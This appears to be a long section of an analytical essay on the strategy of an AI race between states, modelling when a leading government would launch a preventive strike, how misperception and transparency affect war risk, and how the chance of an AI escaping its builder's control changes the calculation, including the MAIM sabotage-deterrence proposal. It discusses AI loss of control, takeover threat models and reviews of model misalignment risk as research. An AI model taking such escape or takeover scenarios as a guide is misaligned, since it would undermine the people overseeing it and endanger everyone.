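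Optimism about a race can have the opposite effect to optimism about a war, because a government that expects to win the race expects to do well if nobody fights. In the inequality, confidence about the race raises q, which favours waiting, while confidence about the war raises e and lowers C, both of which favour attack.

A government that overrates its engineers may well overrate its air force too. Suppose it thinks it has a 90% chance of being first, but also that a strike would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The strike then seems to gain 0.09 and lose only 0.02, so the government attacks. Shared optimism about AI keeps the peace only if the governments are also realistic about war.

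Fey and Ramsay's point about learning from a rival's behaviour also applies to a race, though more weakly. If the rival stays calm through a few months that should frighten it, the leader should consider whether the rival knows something the leader doesn't. But the rival may be calm because it trusts its nuclear weapons, plans to copy the winner or has no idea how far behind it is. Two governments that both wrongly expect to win can therefore go on believing it for a long time.

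### How such a peace ends

If two governments each think they have a 70% chance of being first, at least one of them is wrong, and it will find out by the end of the takeoff at the latest. The risk of war depends on when it finds out. If it finds out years ahead, it has time to catch up or negotiate. If it finds out after the window for attack has closed, it can do nothing, and it will have stayed at peace because of its mistake. The dangerous time is in between, when it knows it is losing and can still attack.

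A government's estimate of its chance of being first can change overnight. A company may release a model that is better than anything in the other country's laboratories, an employee may leak test results, or a spy may report a previously unknown system. If such news lowers the estimate from 70% to 30%, a strike that seemed to gain 15 points and lose 20 now seems to gain 35 for the same loss. The other side has not changed, and may not even know that anything has happened. The government that received the news has a strong reason to keep quiet while it prepares.

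A false report that a rival is ahead can provoke an attack just as well as a true one. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, Miller's president orders the bombing because the Chinese are "on track to finish a few months before we do". A few months is well within the error of any plausible forecast of an AI project. If the president expected to finish three months behind, with an uncertainty of six months either way, as in the earlier example, he would still have about a 31% chance of being first without a war.

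Public argument can also push both countries towards the row in which each expects to be second. Mateusz quotes several American technology executives who warned in the early 2020s that AI rules could let China get ahead, including one who called the American position "relatively precarious". A company that wants lighter regulation or a larger subsidy has reason to make the rival sound close, but it may also tell investors that nobody can catch it. A foreign government that reads both statements will struggle to decide which to believe, and its own ministries may have similar reasons to exaggerate.

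### Why openness can calm a rival or alarm it

In the worked bargain, the trailing side attacks once it thinks the leader has more than about a 78% chance of being first. If it believes the chance is 85% when the true figure is 70%, opening the laboratories would prevent a war. But if it believes the chance is 70% when the true figure is 90%, opening them would start one. Delaney thinks common knowledge about advanced AI probably makes war less likely overall, but acknowledges that a country could become more worried as it learns more about its adversary's progress.

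Sarah Kreps makes a stronger case for openness in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI arrives in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend, and so assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore prefers fast development, as long as governments can track it through published tests, the size of training runs and similar signs. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety.

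Kreps's argument is convincing where governments would otherwise imagine something worse than the truth. But a trailing government might be peaceful because it underestimates how far behind it is. In a fast and transparent race, it would see exactly how little time it had left.

Strength is also easier to prove than weakness. A public test can show that a company's model can find flaws in a rival's software, but no test of that model can show that the company hasn't got a better one. A leader can therefore frighten people more easily than it can reassure them. In Miller's fifth scenario, for example, the American president telephones the Chinese premier with a sincere warning about China's AI, and the premier probably takes it for a trick to slow China down. The president admits that he would have been willing to lie for that purpose.

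Publishing nothing can also alarm a rival. If leaders with small leads publish their results to calm their rivals, a rival will suspect that a leader who publishes nothing has a large lead. A company that has published test results for years and suddenly stops may therefore alarm its rivals, even if it only wanted to protect a trade secret.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, finds a precedent in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev offered three. Inspectors could also have used their visits to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Daley considers a modest arrangement for AI in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check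 the chips' records. Both could continue their work, but neither could surprise the other as easily. However, every extra check may expose something valuable.

Daley adds that if a big lead in AI would be decisive, the side that expects to fall behind may welcome such monitoring, but the leader has little reason to accept it. Combined with the table above, this implies that when each side expects to be first, both may refuse monitoring and so have no warning system when one of them discovers its mistake. When each expects to be second, both should want monitoring, but both are also tempted to attack before they can set it up.

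### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro studied what happens when one state cannot be sure what another is building. Fearon and Powell had mostly treated shifts in power as things that simply happen. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme, which will make it stronger only after a delay. A second state can attack during the delay but may not be able to tell whether the programme exists.

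Suppose one state is considering building a weapon that would shift power in its favour, and a second state could attack to stop it. If the second state can see perfectly whether the first is building the weapon, there is no war, however large the shift in power would be. The second state can credibly threaten to attack any programme it finds, so the first doesn't waste money on one. If the second state can't see perfectly, the first may try to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. The second state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. War becomes more likely as the second state's information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power gets larger relative to the cost of a preventive war.

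A simplified example shows why poor information is dangerous. Suppose the second state would lose 0.5 if its rival got the weapon and 0.2 in a war that was sure to prevent that. It should attack if it puts the chance of a secret programme above 40%. Before hearing from its spies, its estimate is 60%.

- If the spies detect every programme, silence means that there isn't one, and the state holds back.
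- If they detect 60% of programmes, a report that they have found nothing lowers the chance to about 38%. The state still holds back, but only just.
- If they detect 40% of programmes, the same report lowers the chance only to 47%, and the state attacks. More than half of such attacks will hit a country that had no programme.

Debs and Monteiro think the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a war of this kind. American leaders expected fairly small losses in a war against Iraq, since they had won easily in 1991, and thought that an Iraq with nuclear weapons would be far harder to deter or overthrow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they trusted their intelligence agencies less to spot threats in time. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat even a 1% chance of some disasters as a certainty. By the arithmetic above, attacking at 1% makes sense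 only if the losses from the war would be less than a hundredth of those from the disaster. In September 2002, Saddam Hussein agreed to readmit United Nations inspectors after almost four years, but their results were ambiguous, and the American government wanted proof that he had disarmed. The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programmes to make them.

The United States didn't invade North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro explain this by the enormous damage North Korea could do to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. They also think a North Korean bomb would have changed less, since the Americans already had few good military options against the country.

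The political scientist David Lake accepts much of this reasoning but thinks it leaves out the errors that mattered most. He argues that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes and never got the best available information about what the war would cost. In his view, Saddam also misjudged American resolve, and sent mixed signals because he was addressing Iran and his enemies at home as well. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational leader may have several audiences, and that Saddam had been speaking to all of them for more than a decade before the invasion. This is a fair answer about Saddam's ambiguity but a weaker one about Washington, because better inspections can prevent a war only if the government receiving the results is prepared to believe them.

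Uncertainty can also make governments more patient. *Peaceful Uncertainty* revises the usual models so that states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause some wars in the revised model, but fewer than in the older ones, and tests on historical power shifts and wars between states support it. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A state that is unsure how far its rival will rise can wait and update its estimate, but a state that fears a hidden weapon may learn nothing more by waiting.

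Governments in an AI race can watch the general trend, but it may be a poor guide if progress suddenly speeds up, as OpenAI's pretraining did in 2026. The most important system may also be one they haven't heard of. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. It still expects each side to watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". The invasion of Iraq shows that a government may go to war on unreliable intelligence if it expects the war to do it little harm. The harm that the United States and China would expect from a war is a much better reason to hope they avoid one than the poor quality of the evidence.

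### What could a government know in 2026?

Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence to get, but they show only the minimum a country's AI can do, because they leave out anything its companies have kept private. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A foreign government that relied on public rankings would have underestimated the American lead, though the article may have corrected that mistake.

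Hidden models also bias both sides towards optimism, because each government can find out about its own country's hidden models more easily than its rival's. Suppose the best internal model in each country is four months ahead of the best public one, and A is really one month ahead of B. If each compares its own internal model with the other's public one, A will think it is five months ahead and B will think it is three months ahead, so each will expect to be first. A careful analyst would allow for the other side's hidden models, but would have to guess how good they were.

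Computing capacity is harder to hide, and it puts a rough limit on what a rival could be training, though not on how good its methods are. According to Kreps, most of the important progress is in data, private code and private computer clusters, which outsiders can hardly see. Because companies do most of the work and have their own interests, a government may even misjudge the AI being built in its own country.

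Spies can fill some of these gaps. Delaney thinks a state with a few spies inside its adversary's leading project would have a decent idea of its capabilities and plans. Getting in may not be very hard. In 2025, Brundage cited a finding by RAND experts that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers.

Stealing the leader's model at least helps the trailing side catch up. If its spies learn only that the leader is far ahead, the trailing side finds out that it is losing but gets no such help. Security that protects the model but not information about how far ahead the leader is may therefore be the most dangerous kind.

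### What an error of 0.2 does

With a perfect strike and a war cost of 0.2, the break-even point was an 80% chance of being first. A government that believes its chance is 90% will wait, and if the true figure is 70%, it loses 0.1 by not attacking. If it believes its chance is 70% when the true figure is 90%, it will attack and also lose 0.1. But the second mistake also starts a war, and most of the people who suffer in it may live in other countries and not be counted in the attacker's calculation.

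Uncertainty about its chance of being first doesn't by itself change what a government should do. If it thinks that chance is equally likely to be 60% or 100%, it should act as if it were 80%, unless it can wait to learn which is right. But if governments tend to overrate their chances in technology races, as Hanson believed, a sensible one should lower its estimate, which gives it more reason to attack.

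The government should be just as modest about the war. Suppose it lowers its estimated chance of being first from 90% to 70% because its officials are too proud of their laboratories. A perfect strike would now gain 30 points, more than the 20 the war would lose. But the same officials planned the strike, and they may be overconfident about that too. If the strike would remove only 60% of the risk, the gain falls to 18 points, and the government should wait.

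## What if the first system might escape its builder's control?

In the calculations so far, finishing first always benefits the side that does it. But a builder could lose control of a superhuman AI, which could then do enormous harm to everyone, including the builder. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with missiles and cyberweapons, which do most of their damage to the enemy. A leader that takes the danger seriously has to consider how safe each side's system would be, and this can make it more or less likely to attack.

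### Adding a catastrophe to the inequality

Suppose again that finishing first is worth 1 to the leader and finishing second is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −K to both sides. If K is 10, the drop from second place to catastrophe is ten times the drop from first place to second. Let d1 be the chance of catastrophe if the leader's system comes first, and d2 the chance if the rival's does.

Coming first is then worth 1 − d1 − Kd1 on average, and coming second is worth −Kd2. The difference between them is 1 − d1 + K(d2 − d1). A strike still raises the leader's chance of being first by e(1 − q), as in the basic inequality, so attacking now pays if

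e(1 − q)[1 − d1 + K(d2 − d1)] > C.

Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of being first, a strike would remove half of the remaining risk, the war cost is 0.1, and K is 10.

| d1 | d2 | Gain from a strike | What the leader should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | wait |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.12 | attack |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | wait |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.035 | wait, and hope that the rival wins |

Danger gives the leader a reason to attack only if the rival's system is more dangerous than its own. If both are equally dangerous, the case for attack is slightly weaker than before, because finishing first is less likely to be worthwhile. With d1 at 5%, the leader should attack once d2 is above about 15.5%. In the last row, the main threat to the leader is its own project, and a successful strike would only make a catastrophe more likely.

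The inequality compares only two options, and both may be terrible. In the third row, waiting is worth −1.28 because, whoever wins, there is a one-in-five chance of losing 10. If nobody built the system, both sides would probably do at least as well as by coming second, which is worth 0. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, think the danger is much greater than one in five. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If d1 and d2 were both 0.9, the strike would gain the leader only 0.005. Barnett and Scher want an internationally coordinated halt, and they rate an American national project as high-risk for both loss of control and war.

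### Both sides can think their own system is the safer one

The second row requires only a belief that the rival is more reckless, which people form easily. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would probably not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. Chalmers wrote that, on this reasoning, the government would see some risk in an American system but far more in a Chinese one.

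Companies can reason the same way. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when you build the AI and only 60% when anyone else in the race does. He was discussing whether to keep building, but if two states were racing, the same estimates would also favour an attack by the leader in the table, who would gain 0.14 from a strike, against a war cost of 0.1.

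If two governments each think their own system has a 5% risk of escaping control and their rival's has a 20% risk, both have a reason to attack, and at least one of them is wrong about the risks. The leader gains 0.12 from a strike. The trailing side, with a 10% chance of being first, gains about 1.1 from an equally effective strike, which is more than the difference between finishing first and second.

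The leader should be especially suspicious of its own estimate of the risk. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the powers most optimistic about the risk, or most cavalier about it, are more likely to take the lead. Being ahead is therefore some evidence of having underestimated the danger. If the leader in the second row raised its estimate of d1 from 5% to 12%, a strike would gain only 0.084, and the leader should wait.

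### A war to gain ten years

Miller's fifth scenario is the most extreme version of this argument. Chinese scientists are about to activate their AI, and American experts give it a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. The president's spies cannot find the project, so he orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs to kill almost everyone in China. He expects China to retaliate with hundreds of bombs and with biological weapons, and he expects over a billion people to die.

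The president's own team could probably launch an AI within a year, but once China is gone, the team will have no reason to hurry and can spend a decade making the system safe. Some of the team think they could prove mathematically that it would be friendly. The president expects fallout and disease to eventually kill the survivors unless the American AI cleans up the planet, alters people to live with the damage, or moves them to Mars. He is 90% confident of having that AI within 15 years. Trillions of people might live in the future that a friendly AI would make possible, so he concludes that he has a moral duty to start the war.

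His figures barely support him even if the strike is certain to work. Leaving the Chinese alone gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. War gives it a 90% chance of getting the American AI within 15 years, but the AI must also turn out friendly and repair the damage in time. If each of those conditions has a 94% chance, the overall chance of survival is just under 80%, and the president has killed a billion people without improving humanity's chances. The trillions of future lives don't change this comparison, because they depend on survival in both cases.

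The president also knows a surprising amount about a project he cannot find. His experts can estimate its chance of destroying the world, and he is almost certain that it lacks the submarines and underground bases that protect his own project. If he is wrong about that, the Chinese team may survive an attack and launch its AI at once, with even less care. He also assumes that no third country will build its own AI during those ten years.

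His strongest point is the value of time. The inequality treats d1 as fixed, but a winner with no rivals could work more slowly and reduce it. Suppose a strike leaves the attacker with a 95% chance of being first and lets it halve its own risk from 20% to 10%. With K at 10, that reduction alone is worth more than 1. But any other way of gaining the decade would be worth just as much, including the checked limits that Katzke and Futerman favour. The only alternative the president tried was a telephone call to the Chinese premier, who denied having a project. The premier could also reason the same way, and would then have to strike first.

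### How competition erodes safety

A leader's own risk depends partly on how closely its rivals are following. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

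A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

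Information makes things worse in many cases. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is

- zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own;
- one in three if each team knows only its own;
- five in twelve if every team knows everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams in 2013 were close to the first case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Companies that publish test results and pretraining losses have moved much closer to the third case, where information is public. This is a drawback of the openness that Kreps recommends, although public information can be safer than private information when both capability and enmity matter little.

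Lower enmity reduces the chance of disaster in every version of the model. With full information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces that chance from 42% to 23% in the two-team example. Lower enmity corresponds to a higher K, because a team that minds losing less finds disaster worse by comparison. A K of 10 corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09, which gives a chance of disaster between 4% and 5%.

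Teams in the model cannot attack each other, and each knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The model also excludes enmities above 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. A government that thought foreign rule was worse than extinction would take greater risks than any team in the model.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also let states choose between speed and safety, but ask when stopping the race would be in a state's own interest. Each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for maximum safety, which carries none. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and the harm an uncontrolled system would do, which corresponds to K.

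A state that pauses alone loses part of its lead. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, pausing alone divides its odds of winning by about 4.5, so a leader with odds of nine to one (90%) falls to about two to one (67%). If the winner takes everything and K is 10, the leader still does much better by pausing against a racing rival (a payoff of 0.17) than by racing (−0.74). The leader should pause whenever K is above about 1, whatever its rival does.

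The trailing side is harder to persuade, since it has little chance of winning if both pause. The formulas give these outcomes for a winner-take-all race:

| K | Leader has a 90% chance | Race is even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both race | both race |
| 2 | leader pauses, rival races | both pause or both race |
| 5 | both pause | both pause or both race |
| 10 | both pause | both pause |

The cells with two possible outcomes are trust dilemmas of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe. More uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach, as does a smaller advantage from winning. If uncertainty doubles, two equal rivals both pause once K is above about 2.2, instead of 8.9.

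Pausing for safety can give the leader a reason to attack unless its rival also slows down. Suppose a strike would halve the leader's risk of losing, and war would lower its payoff by 0.1. If both sides race and each system has a 15% risk of escaping control, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would gain only about 0.04 from a strike before subtracting the loss from war, so it waits. If the leader pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls to 67% and the rival's system becomes more dangerous than its own. With K at 2, a strike would then gain it about 0.22, which is more than the loss from war.

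Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and each knows how far ahead or behind it is. The race ends when one side succeeds, though a loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. Their "pause" also falls short of a real moratorium, which would leave both states without superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A state that pauses can still win the race, and does so with no danger at all, whereas real caution would leave some risk.

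They argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but none required a government to give up a lead. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

### What caution costs the leader

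In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying the delay is substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

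In the earlier example, the forecast of the gap could easily be six months off in either direction, so a leader that expects to finish six months ahead has about an 84% chance of being first. Such a delay would lower that chance to 78% if the leader lost a full six weeks, and to 50% if it lost six months.

But delaying one training run by six weeks may slow progress by much less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic could spend six more weeks securing one model and hardly reduce its chance of being first.

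Measures that slow the whole field use up much more of the lead. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, but think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. A year is the top of Amodei's range for the lead over China. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

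If a leader slows down, its lead may shrink by less than the length of the delay, because the rival learns from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to train their own models on. If a twelve-month American delay also slowed China by six months, a twelve-month lead would shrink to six, and the leader's chance would fall from 98% to 84%. If the delay didn't slow China, the leader's chance would fall to 50%. Amodei also grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the field.

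Whether a delay is worth losing the lead depends heavily on how dangerous the leader thinks its rival's system is. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and can cut its own risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% by delaying for six months. If the rival's system also has a 20% risk, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 20% to 15%. With K at 10, this is worth the loss of the lead. If the rival's system has a 40% risk, the overall chance rises from 23% to 25%, because the more dangerous side now wins half the time. A leader that distrusts its rival can therefore conclude that moving fast is safer. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

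If rivals all reason this way, they will go faster than they would like. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Outsiders may also doubt that a pause is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage.

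### How well can anyone judge the risk?

The leader has to estimate d1 and d2, and K multiplies any error in the difference between them. If K is 10, an error of five percentage points changes the estimated value of being first by 0.5, or half the original prize.

Even d1 is hard to estimate. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.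 Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

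If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, their good record is poor evidence about the far stronger systems a takeoff would produce. The leader's estimate of d2 will be even less reliable, since no rival is likely to give a foreign government the access that Anthropic gave METR. Suppose the leader puts its own risk at 5% and its rival's at somewhere between 5% and 20%. In the example at the start, the leader should wait if its rival's risk is 5% and attack if it is 20%.

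## Does a threat of force stop a project, or give a reason to build alone?

A government considering such a project may expect other countries to attack it. In the 2009 LessWrong thread, wedrifid thought that bombs would stop a public American project before it got far, while DanArmak thought the builders would work in secret. Who is right depends on how likely an attack is to succeed and on what the builder thinks its rivals will do if it gives up.

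### The threatened builder's choice

Suppose that finishing first is again worth 1 to the builder and finishing second is worth 0. If no attack stops the builder, it has a chance q of finishing first. Let k be the chance that an attack does stop it, and H the harm it suffers in that case. Building is then worth

(1 − k)q − kH.

If the builder holds back, its rival might build the system anyway, which is as bad for the builder as finishing second. Let r be the chance of this, and m the value of a world in which nobody builds the system. Holding back is then worth

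(1 − r)m.

Suppose q is 0.8, k is 0.5, H is 0.3 and m is 0.5. Without the threat, building would be worth 0.8, and the builder would go ahead whatever its rival did. With the threat, building is worth only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. If the rival has a 20% chance of building anyway, holding back is worth 0.4, so the threat stops the project. If that chance is 80%, holding back is worth only 0.1, and the builder goes ahead despite the threat.

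| Chance that an attack stops the project (k) | Value of building | When the builder should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.525 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | if r is below 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | if r is below 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | if r is below 0.72 |
| 0.75 | −0.025 | always |

In the second row, the threat is too weak to deter even a builder that is certain its rival will hold back. In the last row, it deters even a builder that is certain its rival will go ahead. Between these two cases, whether the threat works depends on how likely the builder thinks its rival is to hold back. Hanson's builder, which is forced to go ahead because other projects would take over the world if its own did not, puts r close to 1.

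Threats work best on parties that were unlikely to win anyway, and worst on the leader, the party everyone else most wants to stop. With k at 0.5, a builder with a 20% chance of finishing first should hold back even if its rival is sure to continue. A builder with a 95% chance should hold back only if r is below 0.35.

An attacker can try to make up for this by threatening more harm. If H were 1 instead of 0.3, building would be worth −0.1 and even a distrustful leader should give up. But few governments would believe that a rival would start a ruinous war over data centres. If the larger threat lowers k to 0.2, building is worth 0.44, and the leader should go ahead even when r is only 20%.

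### Secrecy and haste

In a later LessWrong thread, another commenter wanted an AI that would act only on what all of humanity agreed about, and thought rival builders should commit in advance to cooperating. DanArmak instead expected war once governments and generals understood what AI could do. Each would fight to keep the others from building it first, and an army with its own project would destroy a civilian laboratory with little hesitation. DanArmak therefore argued that the builders' first rule should be absolute secrecy, "or you get bombed right away". Their second should be to launch as early as possible, whatever it took, and to make the AI a singleton controlled either by them or by nobody.

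DanArmak also asked how a state could commit to not having a secret project. The other commenter suggested complete openness about all government and military matters, which would be a good answer if any government were willing to try it. *Self-improving AGI*, another LessWrong post, questioned whether it was wise even to talk about such systems. Talk did no harm as long as outsiders took the idea for science fiction, but the post expressed concern that this would change as the technology advanced.

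In the formula, secrecy lowers k. Suppose a secret project is slower, so that q falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but is so hard to find that k falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Building in secret is then worth 0.42, compared with 0.25 for building openly and 0.4 for holding back when r is 20%. The threat would have stopped the builder if building openly were the only option, but here it leads the builder to work in secret. If the rival's spies are good and k falls only to 0.45, building in secret is worth about 0.2, and the builder should hold back.

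The largest AI projects are now harder to hide from spies because they need enormous data centres, whereas DanArmak was picturing a research team that could go into hiding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. A government could build one deep underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and fitting in ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. Insiders could still expose the project, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of digging.

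What a data centre is doing is much easier to hide than the building itself. A company can train its most powerful model in well-known buildings and keep the results secret. Leading American companies already keep their results secret for a time. A foreign government then knows where to strike, but it can't tell whether a strike is necessary.

Hiding the whole project may also become easier. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that better chips, better algorithms and ways of training one model across many sites will eventually let developers surpass today's best systems without giant data centres. A builder that cannot hide its project now might therefore wait a few years and try again.

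DanArmak's other remedy is to build faster, which leaves less time for an attack. Suppose hurrying lowers k from 0.5 to 0.3, with q at 0.8. Building is then worth 0.47. But if hurrying also adds a 5% risk that the finished system escapes control, causing a catastrophe worth −10 on the same scale, building is worth only about 0.16, less than without hurrying. A government frightened of an attack may not make this calculation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was falling behind.

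### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw the opposite conclusion from the same threat. They think states that understand the threat will not try to build superintelligence alone, because they will expect rivals to wreck the project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

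The threat comes in steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, so that training goes badly and nobody is sure why.
3. Hackers openly disrupt the data centres or their power supply.
4. The armed forces attack the data centres or power stations.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the early steps to be enough and say physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as a precedent for the second step.

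Superintelligence Strategy argues that states have reason to stop a rival's race for superintelligence whether or not the rival would keep control of it. If the rival loses control, everyone's survival is in danger. If it keeps control, other states' survival is still in danger, because it can then dictate to them. The paper also argues that AI projects are easy to damage and very hard to protect, since nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. It concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters such projects, is already the default between the AI superpowers and needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

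Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this to reject two other plans. One is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which satellites would detect and China would not ignore. The other is a voluntary moratorium. They expect it to fail unless it is backed by a threat of force, because armies want the dangerous capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

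In the builder's formula so far, a builder that held back could only hope that its rival did the same. Under MAIM, it can also attack a rival that doesn't. Suppose r is 0.8, and sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the rival's project and restoring the outcome worth 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3, more than the 0.25 from building, so in this case even a builder that distrusts its rival should hold back.

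But this calculation leaves out what the attacker itself loses by attacking. The builder expects to have to attack in 80% of cases, so if it loses more than about 0.06 from each attack, building is again the better choice. MAIM therefore works much better with quiet sabotage than with missiles.

### What MAIM requires

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the standoff will need maintenance, as nuclear deterrence did. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have struck first. Hendrycks and his co-authors want a similar understanding that states will not fortify their largest data centres, since even rumours of such work could alarm a rival.

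They also want each side to know which actions belong to which step of escalation, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They say states should get better at sabotaging AI projects with cyberattacks, which would give them less reason to use missiles, and should build large data centres far from cities in case someone uses missiles anyway. States should also keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists, who might not respond to threats.

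Finally, the saboteur has to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might in future examine the code at a site and report only whether the project complied with agreed limits. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of better AI would accept more and more inspection until they could develop it without provoking each other.

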